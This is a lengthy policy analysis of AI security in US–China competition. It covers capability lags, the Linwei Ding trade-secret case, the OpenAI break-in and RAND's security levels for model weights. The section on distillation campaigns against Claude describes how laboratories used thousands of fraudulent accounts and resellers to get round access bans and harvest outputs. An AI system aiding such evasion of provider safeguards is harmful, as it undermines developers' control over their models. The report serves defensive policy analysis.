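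In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in cost as well as performance. By 2026, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. UK AISI also compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks that both solved every time. It paid $12.50 a task for Opus and estimated that DeepSeek's model would cost $0.28. An attacker could therefore make more than 40 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, but extra attempts don't help with a task that the weaker model can never do.

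Once a model is good enough for a particular job, its distance from the best American model matters much less, so a rival may not need to reach the frontier. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

### Why a short lag does not reveal its cause

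The House committees say that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The measured lags are equally consistent with that claim and with Chinese laboratories having done most of the work themselves.

Commey's model helps to explain why. If a rival takes six months on average to match each American model, its methods together succeed at a rate of 2 a year. Suppose theft and distillation contribute 1.5 of that and independent work 0.5. Stopping all theft and distillation would then lengthen the average wait to two years. If they contribute only 0.2 of the 2, stopping them would lengthen it to less than seven months. The six-month lag is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell whether perfect security would add eighteen months to America's lead or three weeks.

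Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months later, using about an eleventh of the training computation. That is a larger reduction than half a year of better methods would produce at Aschenbrenner's estimated rate of threefold a year. Moonshot might have found better methods, read about them, distilled an American model, or tuned its own model to the tests. Data on computing power do not show which of these explains the result, and Epoch's estimate of GPT-5's training computation could also be badly wrong.

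Changes in the lag are just as ambiguous, because it can shrink when the follower speeds up or when the leader delays a release. The direction of change also depends on the measure. UK AISI's estimates of the lag in cyber fell between 2025 and July 2026, while Epoch's estimate for general ability rose slightly.

The measurements put the lead that closed American laboratories had in 2026 at roughly four to eight months, after whatever theft, distillation and imitation they failed to prevent. That is well short of the one or two years that Aschenbrenner wanted. Nobody has measured how large the lead would be if those laboratories published their best models, because none of them does. If publishing cut the lead to three months, the invented figure used earlier, America would have to improve its models 1.33 times as fast to keep the same gap in capability if its closed lead is four months, and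 2.67 times as fast if it is eight.

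## Documented theft and extraction from AI companies

Court cases, company disclosures and government statements show some of what outsiders have taken from American AI companies. A rival might want a model's weights, the know-how for building it, or its outputs (the answers it gives users). The public evidence that outsiders have taken know-how and outputs is much stronger than the evidence that they have taken weights.

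### Weights

In the best-known public accusations against Chinese companies and individuals, American prosecutors accused a Google engineer of taking designs for chips and supercomputers, and American laboratories have accused Chinese ones of harvesting outputs from American models. Neither accusation involves a frontier model's weights. The best support for Zuckerberg's 2024 letter would be a case of a government caught with an American laboratory's most capable model, and neither accusation is an example of that.

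Model weights have also leaked online. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers on request, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online, and the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an older Mistral model leaked by a customer's employee. Nobody has shown that a state was behind either leak.

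An absence of known state thefts would be weak evidence that none had happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. A company that does notice may keep quiet, and so may an intelligence agency that doesn't want to reveal how it found out. Historians publicly identified the atomic spy Oscar Seborer only in 2019, more than 70 years after his espionage.

The less likely a theft is to become public, the less the absence of reports should reassure anyone. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a particular model, and that a theft would have had a 20% chance of becoming public by now. If no theft has been reported, their estimate should fall only from 30% to 26%. If a theft would have had a 90% chance of becoming public, it should fall to 4%.

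When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, an American laboratory could compare them with its own, so a company that had stolen a model would be unwise to publish it. An intelligence service could avoid this check by running a stolen model only on its own computers.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's custom AI chips, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. They covered the hardware and software used to train and run models, not the models themselves.

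While Ding was copying the files, a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him as its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a company document said of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, he had an intern use his Google badge to make him appear to be at the office. He also applied to a Chinese government programme for attracting talent.

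Prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in March 2024 and expanded the charges in 2025 to seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove espionage, they had to show that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge but upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

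On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts.

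In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms. One of them, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denied having invested in Zhisuan (The Straits Times, *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*). China's commerce ministry said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

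The Ding case is better evidence of weak security than of state espionage. One employee copied documents for most of a year and, if the judge is right, did it badly. A trained intelligence service would presumably do better. It is much less clear what China gained. Ding told investors that he could build a supercomputer from Google's technology, but neither the Justice Department's account of the trial nor the reports on the sanctions describe him building one. He would also have needed thousands of chips, much as the Soviet Union still needed plutonium after it had the design of the bomb.

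### The break-in at OpenAI

In July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

OpenAI told its staff and board about the break-in in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and its executives believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of it about 15 months later, and only because someone talked to a newspaper.

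After the break-in, Aschenbrenner, then still at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to keep its secrets from China and other adversaries. The incident fits his later argument in *Situational Awareness* that insights are short enough to leak in conversation. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how valuable the stolen discussions were or whether they reached a rival laboratory.

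### How distillation works

A rival can distil a closed model without breaking into anything, by sending it many requests and training a model on the answers. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes adversarial when a developer does it at scale without the provider's permission.

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match all the probabilities that another model gives to every possible next word, perhaps 90% to "Paris" and 3% to "Lyon". Paid services do not reveal enough of these probabilities to do this, as Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. The student therefore learns from the text alone. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see all the probabilities, so publishing a model's weights also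 makes the model easier to distil.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways to use a stronger model in CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026):

- to write new training material, such as practice tasks with good solutions;
- to reveal its step-by-step reasoning, which the student then imitates;
- to clean existing data by removing errors, duplicates and junk;
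- to grade the student's own attempts.

Grading matters because of reinforcement learning, in which a model trains by trying many solutions to a problem and learning from those that succeed. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large piece of software still works properly after being rewritten in another programming language.

### The campaigns against Claude

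In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, and censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision |
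| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and use of tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The laboratories used resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any account that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. Reselling access to Claude is an established trade in China. According to CNAS, the leading reseller has made over 50,000 sales, and another company lists the cost of bans among its operating expenses.

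Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases confirmation from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

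All of these claims come from Anthropic, whose post describes the evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping distillation and uses the findings to argue for export controls. But other companies reported similar activity at about the same time.

### What OpenAI, Google and the White House reported

OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect American models' outputs, and had got round OpenAI's restrictions by routing requests through intermediaries. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes from the disclosure and adds that Microsoft's researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024. Google reported a single campaign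 of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract its model's reasoning, but did not explicitly name who was behind it.

In a memorandum of 23 April 2026 (NSTM-4), the White House also accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models, and promised to help companies defend themselves. The government may have intelligence of its own, but the detailed public evidence comes from the companies.

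A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would have the State Department regularly identify and publicly list those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them.

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it faced a further accusation, which it denied. In a podcast recorded the following week, Lambert complained that many of the arguments about distillation were bad. Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute, because Moonshot publishes its models' weights but not their training data. A model that writes like Claude might have learned from Claude, from another model that had, or from the many Claude answers people have posted online.

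### How much distillation explains

Anthropic reported the number of exchanges but not their length. Lambert assumed each was 10,000 to 25,000 tokens long, which gives a total of roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. The Allen Institute's open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of comparable training material, so he thinks the extracted data could meaningfully improve a model. But if the exchanges averaged only 1,000 tokens, the total was under 17 billion.

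On Lambert's assumption, DeepSeek got between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, which he expects to make a negligible difference to its next model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that developers have distilled DeepSeek's own R1 with only about 4 billion tokens, which gives some reason to doubt him. But DeepSeek got fewer tokens than that, and some came from grading and politically sensitive questions, which would have taught its model little about reasoning.

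The distillation of R1 is one of the few cases with public before-and-after figures. Developers trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family on R1's outputs and tested them on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and hard science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Parameters in use at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
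| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA. Someone who looked only at MATH would think it had almost caught up with its teacher. Distillation could therefore help explain why Chinese models look closest to the frontier on familiar public tests, though tuning a model to those tests would have the same effect.

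Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the computing power needed by a factor of several on GPQA, and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. It distrusts the larger figure because savings that differ so much between tests may not carry over to general ability. R1 is also unusually easy to distil because it shows its reasoning in full, while many American developers hide their models' reasoning.

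In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI's "weak" guess is that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage several times smaller but doesn't eliminate it. That would still be a large gain, since at Aschenbrenner's estimated pace of progress, a threefold saving in computing power equals the gain from a year of better methods.

CNAS argues that the companies would not have gone to such trouble unless distillation was worthwhile. It also cites a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese AI companies to stop relying on "shortcuts". The companies' effort is weaker evidence than it seems, because buying answers is cheap compared with buying chips, and a company might reasonably do it for a small improvement.

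CNAS admits that nobody can isolate the effect of distillation. That would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and comparing the results. Outsiders have neither the data nor the model as it was before distillation, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores can't replace this experiment because, as with Kimi K3's uneven results, either distillation or the developers' own priorities could explain why Chinese models do better at coding than at abstract puzzles. CNAS still thinks the existing evidence is enough to justify countermeasures.

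Sceptics accept that distillation helps. Lambert doubts that it is crucial, mainly because the best models now depend on large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Another model can supply problems and mark the attempts, but the developer still has to run them all on its own chips. He also says that training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, likewise calls distilled data a good starting point for teaching a model to reason but not the main source of Chinese progress. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, losing access would probably be a temporary setback, mostly for independent laboratories that lack the data of companies such as ByteDance.

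These are informed judgements by people who also lack the missing experiment. Together, the sceptics and Epoch AI suggest that distillation is likely to save Chinese laboratories a useful amount of time and money, but unlikely to account for most of their capabilities. That is too vague to choose between the two illustrations given earlier, in which stopping all theft and distillation would add either eighteen months or three weeks to America's lead.

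### Selling access to a closed model

The campaigns against Claude support part of Zuckerberg's argument. Even if a closed model's weights are secure, rivals can copy its abilities from the answers the company sells. The campaigns also weaken Amodei's argument about chips. A laboratory that buys Claude's answers is in effect using American chips, and Lambert thinks this is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips into China.

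But a rival gets less from distilling a model than from having its published weights, and gets it later. The rival has to wait until the model is on sale, collect its answers and then train a model of its own. In Epoch AI's example, the training alone might take three months. MiniMax took only a day to start targeting Anthropic's new model, but it still had to do the training. If Anthropic had published the weights, MiniMax could have had the whole model that day and distilled it as well.

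A company also has more control over this leak than over espionage. It can hide the model's reasoning, check its customers' identities, or keep its best model for internal use for a few months. It could even stop selling direct access and offer the model only inside its own products. Lambert thinks no leading laboratory will do this soon, because direct access is too important to its business.

Milder measures face practical difficulties. Cloud companies such as Amazon also sell access to American models, and they promise not to show customers' requests to the models' developers. Other services pass requests to several providers and conceal who sent them, so no single company sees the whole campaign. CNAS wants the government to make clear that companies may share warning signs without breaking competition law. It also wants sanctions on the resellers, and later on the Chinese laboratories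 if they continue. The Just Security article proposes a similar escalation aimed directly at the laboratories, but concedes that it is hard to measure how much any campaign improved a model. Lambert doubts that anyone could block distillation completely and thinks restrictions on chips would do far more.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, although Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Zhipu might have obtained outputs through a partner, or distilled other strong American models that were on sale in the meantime, and the comparison covers a narrow skill. Still, keeping Mythos Preview off the market did not stop a Chinese laboratory from developing a similar ability, so the case offers little support for tighter access.

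Once a Chinese laboratory has learned something from an American model and published a model of its own, others can distil the published model without using an American service. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* suggests that open models may be easier to learn from because developers can modify them. To stop distillation, American companies would therefore have to keep each new model away from every Chinese laboratory that publishes its work, since a single failure could spread what that laboratory learned to the rest.

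## Expert assessments of what it takes to keep a state out

Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters (individual weights), which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 1.4 terabytes. Either would fit on a pocket-sized drive, so Zuckerberg's remark about thumb drives was not far off. But a thief first has to reach the weights, then copy them to a drive or send them over a network without being stopped. Protection therefore depends on who can reach the weights and how much data can leave the place where the company keeps them.

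### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of what it takes to keep a state out usually draw on *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024), an American research organisation, worked out how to stop progressively stronger attackers. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six information security specialists from national security agencies. It compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights, in nine groups. These include software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery, break-ins and tampered equipment from suppliers. RAND found evidence that attackers had already used most of the 38 in real attacks.

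The experts then rated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs | one person, several days, up to $1,000 | multifactor login, basic staff training |
| 2 | opportunistic professionals | one skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | weights only on servers, outside security tests |
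| 3 | crime syndicates and insiders | ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | no direct reading of the weights, checks on staff |
| 4 | standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | isolated storage, physical limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

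RAND separates the operations that a leading cyber power can run more than 100 times a year from the few it gives top priority, whereas Zuckerberg argued in 2024 as if a state were a single kind of attacker. A company at level 4 would probably stop most of the routine operations, so the rival would have to use one of its few top-priority operations on that company.

A billion dollars is also far more than the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, according to RAND. That comparison exaggerates the protection, because intelligence services reuse tools and access they have already paid for. RAND warns that one more operation can add much less cost than developing it in full.

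RAND nonetheless concluded in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible". On that assessment, Zuckerberg was right that a company could not reliably keep out a state that had made stealing the company's model a top priority. Aschenbrenner's security expert had said much the same.

### Limiting what can leave

At level 3, even authorised researchers cannot open the file of weights directly. They work through restricted software, and RAND suggests letting each of them take out no more than a gigabyte of results a month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need about 117 years to remove a 1.4-terabyte model. An attacker who took over 50 accounts, the maximum in RAND's example, would need 28 months.

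A thief may not need the whole file, however. A model stored at two bytes a parameter can still work reasonably well at half a byte, which would shrink Llama 3 405B from 810 gigabytes to about 203. In some designs, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the size of the full file. If so, the attacker with 50 accounts would need less than three months to steal it. This helps explain why some of the experts insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the low tens, though others thought that unnecessary or impractical.

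Level 4 replaces software limits with physical ones, such as cables that can carry only a little data. RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves the protected system each year to about 5% of the size of the weights, though it says the right figure needs more research. For a 1.4-terabyte model, that is 70 gigabytes a year, so a thief would need 20 years to take the whole model, or two years to take a tenth. Even two years is far longer than the four-to-eight-month lead that American models had in 2026.

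A company that sells access to a model also has to send out its answers, and these use up the data allowance. A token takes up about four bytes of plain text, so the annual allowance of 70 gigabytes is roughly 17.5 billion tokens. If Lambert's assumption about the length of the exchanges is right, the three Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused of distillation exchanged 150 to 400 billion tokens with Claude. Even if Claude wrote only a quarter of those, these three customers would have used more than twice the allowance. A company could run many separate copies, each with its own limit, but an attacker who got into several could take a different part of the weights from each. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and imposed little burden, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

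Level 5 keeps the weights off the internet, except where the company needs them to serve customers. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network, and several people must approve every transfer. RAND said companies would need new equipment to serve customers at this level, and probably help from national security agencies to meet all its requirements.

RAND also recommends several independent layers of defence, with two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Each should hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 25% with two layers, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. Real layers are rarely this independent, since one corrupt administrator or compromised chip might open several at once. Layers on one route also don't protect other routes, so a company with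 superb network security can still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a badly protected server.

### Ideas are harder to contain

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework from model weights to the methods that make models better or cheaper. It keeps the five classes of attacker and the nine groups of attack vectors, but lists 44 vectors, 38 of them from the earlier work. The six new ones mostly involve watching or listening to researchers, drawing them into conversation, or learning from people who have left the company.

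IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that weights are too large for anyone to memorise or dictate. But a method may be known to everyone who has worked on it, and may also be in code, design documents and management slides. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Participants in their workshop thought that something like the attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. That mechanism is one of the most valuable ideas in the field and underlies the transformer, the design on which modern language models are based.

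Not every insight can be passed on in conversation. A complete training system, for example, might run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Some methods are visible from outside once a product is on sale, so secrecy protects them only until launch. Others will be obsolete, or independently rediscovered, within weeks.

The experts rated several ways of getting at insights as feasible even for amateurs, because they depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Examples include exposed passwords, badly configured systems and talkative former employees. An intelligence service could use the same methods, but a company can cheaply remove some of the risk by avoiding such mistakes.

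The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up the secrets so that each person knows only some of them. It becomes stricter at each level:

- At level 2, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it.
- At level 3, the company sets up formal compartments with lists of authorised people and separate confidentiality agreements.
- At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so that a planted employee should be able to reach only one of them.
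- At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and each compartment buys its equipment through separate channels.

Researchers would notice some of the constraints at level 3, and levels 4 and 5 would change how they live. At level 4, they would face strict rules on foreign travel, report certain relationships, submit publications and social media posts for review, and be checked when leaving secure rooms. They could work remotely only from approved places and could not use AI coding assistants that run on outside servers, though an AI laboratory could presumably run its own inside the building. At level 5, they could not work remotely on protected methods, and the company might provide living quarters on site.

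The damage compartments do to research could be greater than the inconvenience they cause. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas, which compartments prevent. America's wartime secrecy orders seem to have delayed inventions that would have built on the hidden ones. A company could reduce the loss by separating projects that would gain little from each other's findings, if it can identify them in advance.

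### How much the experts could know

Asking experts is a sensible way to find out which attacks a company should worry about, partly because the public record is incomplete. Many of the national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a study of published cases alone would miss them. But readers cannot check what the specialists know.

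The experts were also least certain about states, the attackers that matter most here. They largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 and about what amateurs and criminals could do. Their views on states ranged from the claim that level 3 would stop everyone to the claim that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND's benchmarks for levels 4 and 5 are a compromise between experts who disagreed about whether such measures were necessary or could work.

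RAND's ratings for individual attack methods are rough averages on a scale of 1 to 5. They generally describe an attack on an ordinary technology company with level 1 security, so they do not give the probability that a state would steal model weights from a particular laboratory at level 4, or from one that had adopted half the measures.

The study of insights rests on a smaller group of twenty people, who took part in a workshop in May 2025, half of them in person. They gave yes-or-no ratings, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted into a five-point scale. Most were security specialists, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the group was well suited to finding leaks but not to estimating how much research a laboratory would lose by closing them. Background seems to have affected opinions on security too. People from intelligence agencies mostly thought shielded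 rooms and soundproofing were essential, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

A realistic test of one company's defences would be better evidence than a rating. RAND's level 4 requires such tests, in which teams repeatedly try to smuggle weights out of the protected system. If a team succeeded, that would show the defences could not keep a state out, but a foreign intelligence service might still succeed where the team failed.

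### Where the developers stand

Companies' promises are easier to find than proof that they have kept them. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI both published policies that match safety measures to a model's capabilities. RAND wrote the following year that such frameworks had not yet defined concrete plans for security. A company can use these policies to state what it intends to do, and the system card for a new model to report what it has done, but outsiders would still need an independent test to know whether the protection works.

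Outside assessments are cautious or unfavourable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write only that most frontier developers "might already" use many of the measures at the lower levels. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports on an investigation that concluded that neither the data centres nor the laboratories could stop a state from stealing weights. By RAND's later standard, Google was below level 3 for protecting insights in 2022 and 2023, when one engineer copied confidential documents for most of a year. These assessments do not show what level any particular company had reached by 2026.

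Independent checks would be easier with an agreed standard. IAPS, which consulted 21 experts, reported that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. Existing standards don't fully suit them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods that work in an ordinary office network may be infeasible at an AI data centre's data volumes, and that shutting systems down to contain a break-in wastes expensive computing time. In July 2026 NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which analyses the threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations. The agenda for a workshop that month, published by NIST (2026), lists talks on a RAND standard for level 3, a CAISI framework and a standard for level 5.

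The level 5 standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of AI laboratory security engineers, data centre companies and government specialists founded in March 2025. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), aims to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's chief information security officer, contributed to the draft, which is good evidence that the companies take the problem seriously, but not that either has solved it.

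Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, the model weights would sit in even more isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. The network is for training models and using them inside the company. The group mainly has in mind a laboratory close to automating its own research. Such a company would get more value from using its best model itself than from selling access to it, so it could avoid the conflict between limiting output and serving customers.

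Several problems remain unsolved:

- Current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, and their makers' security guarantees do not cover physical attacks. New features take chipmakers years to develop.
- Private companies may be unable to vet staff thoroughly enough without the government's help.
- No one can reliably detect training data that a sophisticated attacker has tampered with.
- If long-distance links cannot be secured against a state, companies may be unable to train one model across several sites, because they would have to move large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives.

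A site is easier to secure if it only runs finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies could already build such sites to level 5 with proven technology, using components that let data pass in only one direction. This partly overturns RAND's verdict of two years earlier. Because the software would be fixed and the connections limited, RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. But a model has to be trained before it reaches such a centre, and if the training site is at level 3, a spy can take the weights there.

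### The price of strict security

Strict security slows the company that adopts it but not a rival's own research, so a leader could lose more from the delay than it gains from the protection. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether the benefits of strong security outweighed its drawbacks, but they generally did not deny the need for it or the drawbacks. None of the assessments includes a measurement of those drawbacks, so Aschenbrenner's 10% remains a guess.

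The formula of pace times lag gives the point at which security stops paying for itself. Suppose a laboratory leads by six months.

| Loss of speed from security | Lead needed to keep the same gap in capability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7 months |
| 25% | 8 months |
| 50% | 12 months |

In Commey's model, where each of the rival's methods adds to its overall rate of success, security that stops all theft widens the gap in capability only if theft's share of that rate is larger than the share of speed the leader gives up. If theft supplies a tenth of the rival's success, for example, the gap widens only if security slows the leader by less than a tenth. If the rival depends mostly on distillation and its own research, even moderately burdensome security against spies could shrink the gap in capability, although the lead in time would still grow.

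The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to prepare the buildings, chips and vetting in advance, so that they can switch to security level 5 within six months of deciding to. They could then work at nearly full speed until they had built a model that justified the switch. But six months is about as long as the American lead in 2026, so a laboratory that waited until then might lose its lead during the switch.

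A company can also protect its weights more strictly than its ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of pursuing security level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. Most researchers would never need to copy a frontier model's weights, but nearly all need to talk to colleagues. Strict protection of weights would still limit the tools researchers could use. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work require full access to the weights, and so fail even at level 3. Popular machine-learning software would probably not pass a strict level 4 review, because it depends on too much outside code.

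The larger drawback is that level 2 is meant to stop a lone professional hacker with $10,000, not a disgruntled employee, let alone an intelligence service. A company that chose this combination would be accepting that a determined state could learn its methods. Aschenbrenner would regard those methods as the more important secret, since one good method can improve every model a rival builds afterwards.

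Whether he is right depends largely on how many chips the rival can get. Stolen weights contain the results of the victim's training, so they are worth most to a country that lacks the means to repeat it. A stolen method is worth little without the chips, data and engineers to use it. Guarding weights strictly and ideas lightly therefore makes sense against a rival that is short of chips, but much less sense against one that can buy as many as it wants.

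## The record of export controls on chips and models

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. The United States restricts China's access to those chips and to the tools and parts it would need to make its own. A laboratory that is short of chips has to train a smaller model, train a large one more slowly, or find a method that needs less computing power. Chip controls therefore create a lag unless more efficient methods fully offset the shortage.

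### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the main controls on 7 October 2022. BIS said they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced computing chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then designed the H800, which it could still sell in China because the chip complied with the new limits.

In October 2023 BIS replaced its limit on the speed at which chips exchange data with a limit on performance density, which is roughly how much computing power a chip packs into its area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) adds that the bureau extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries because Chinese buyers had been getting round the rules through third countries. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with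 data, to the controls, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor* (2024).

Policy then became less consistent. Nvidia had made another compliant chip, the H20, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before the Commerce Department began requiring licences for it in April 2025. Washington lifted that restriction in July, and Beijing then restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the more powerful H200, and a rule on chips of that class followed in January 2026. Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argued that the controls should stay because China's chipmakers could not catch up.

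In November 2026 BIS issued an interim rule on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 newer Nvidia chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary.

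### How short of chips is China?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same power on paper. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have* puts China's total at about 2.8 million, including chips that Chinese companies can use remotely. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated the total from the work China's AI industry does, rather than from its supply of chips, and got almost the same number. The two compared results only after both had finished, though the second admits to more guesswork.

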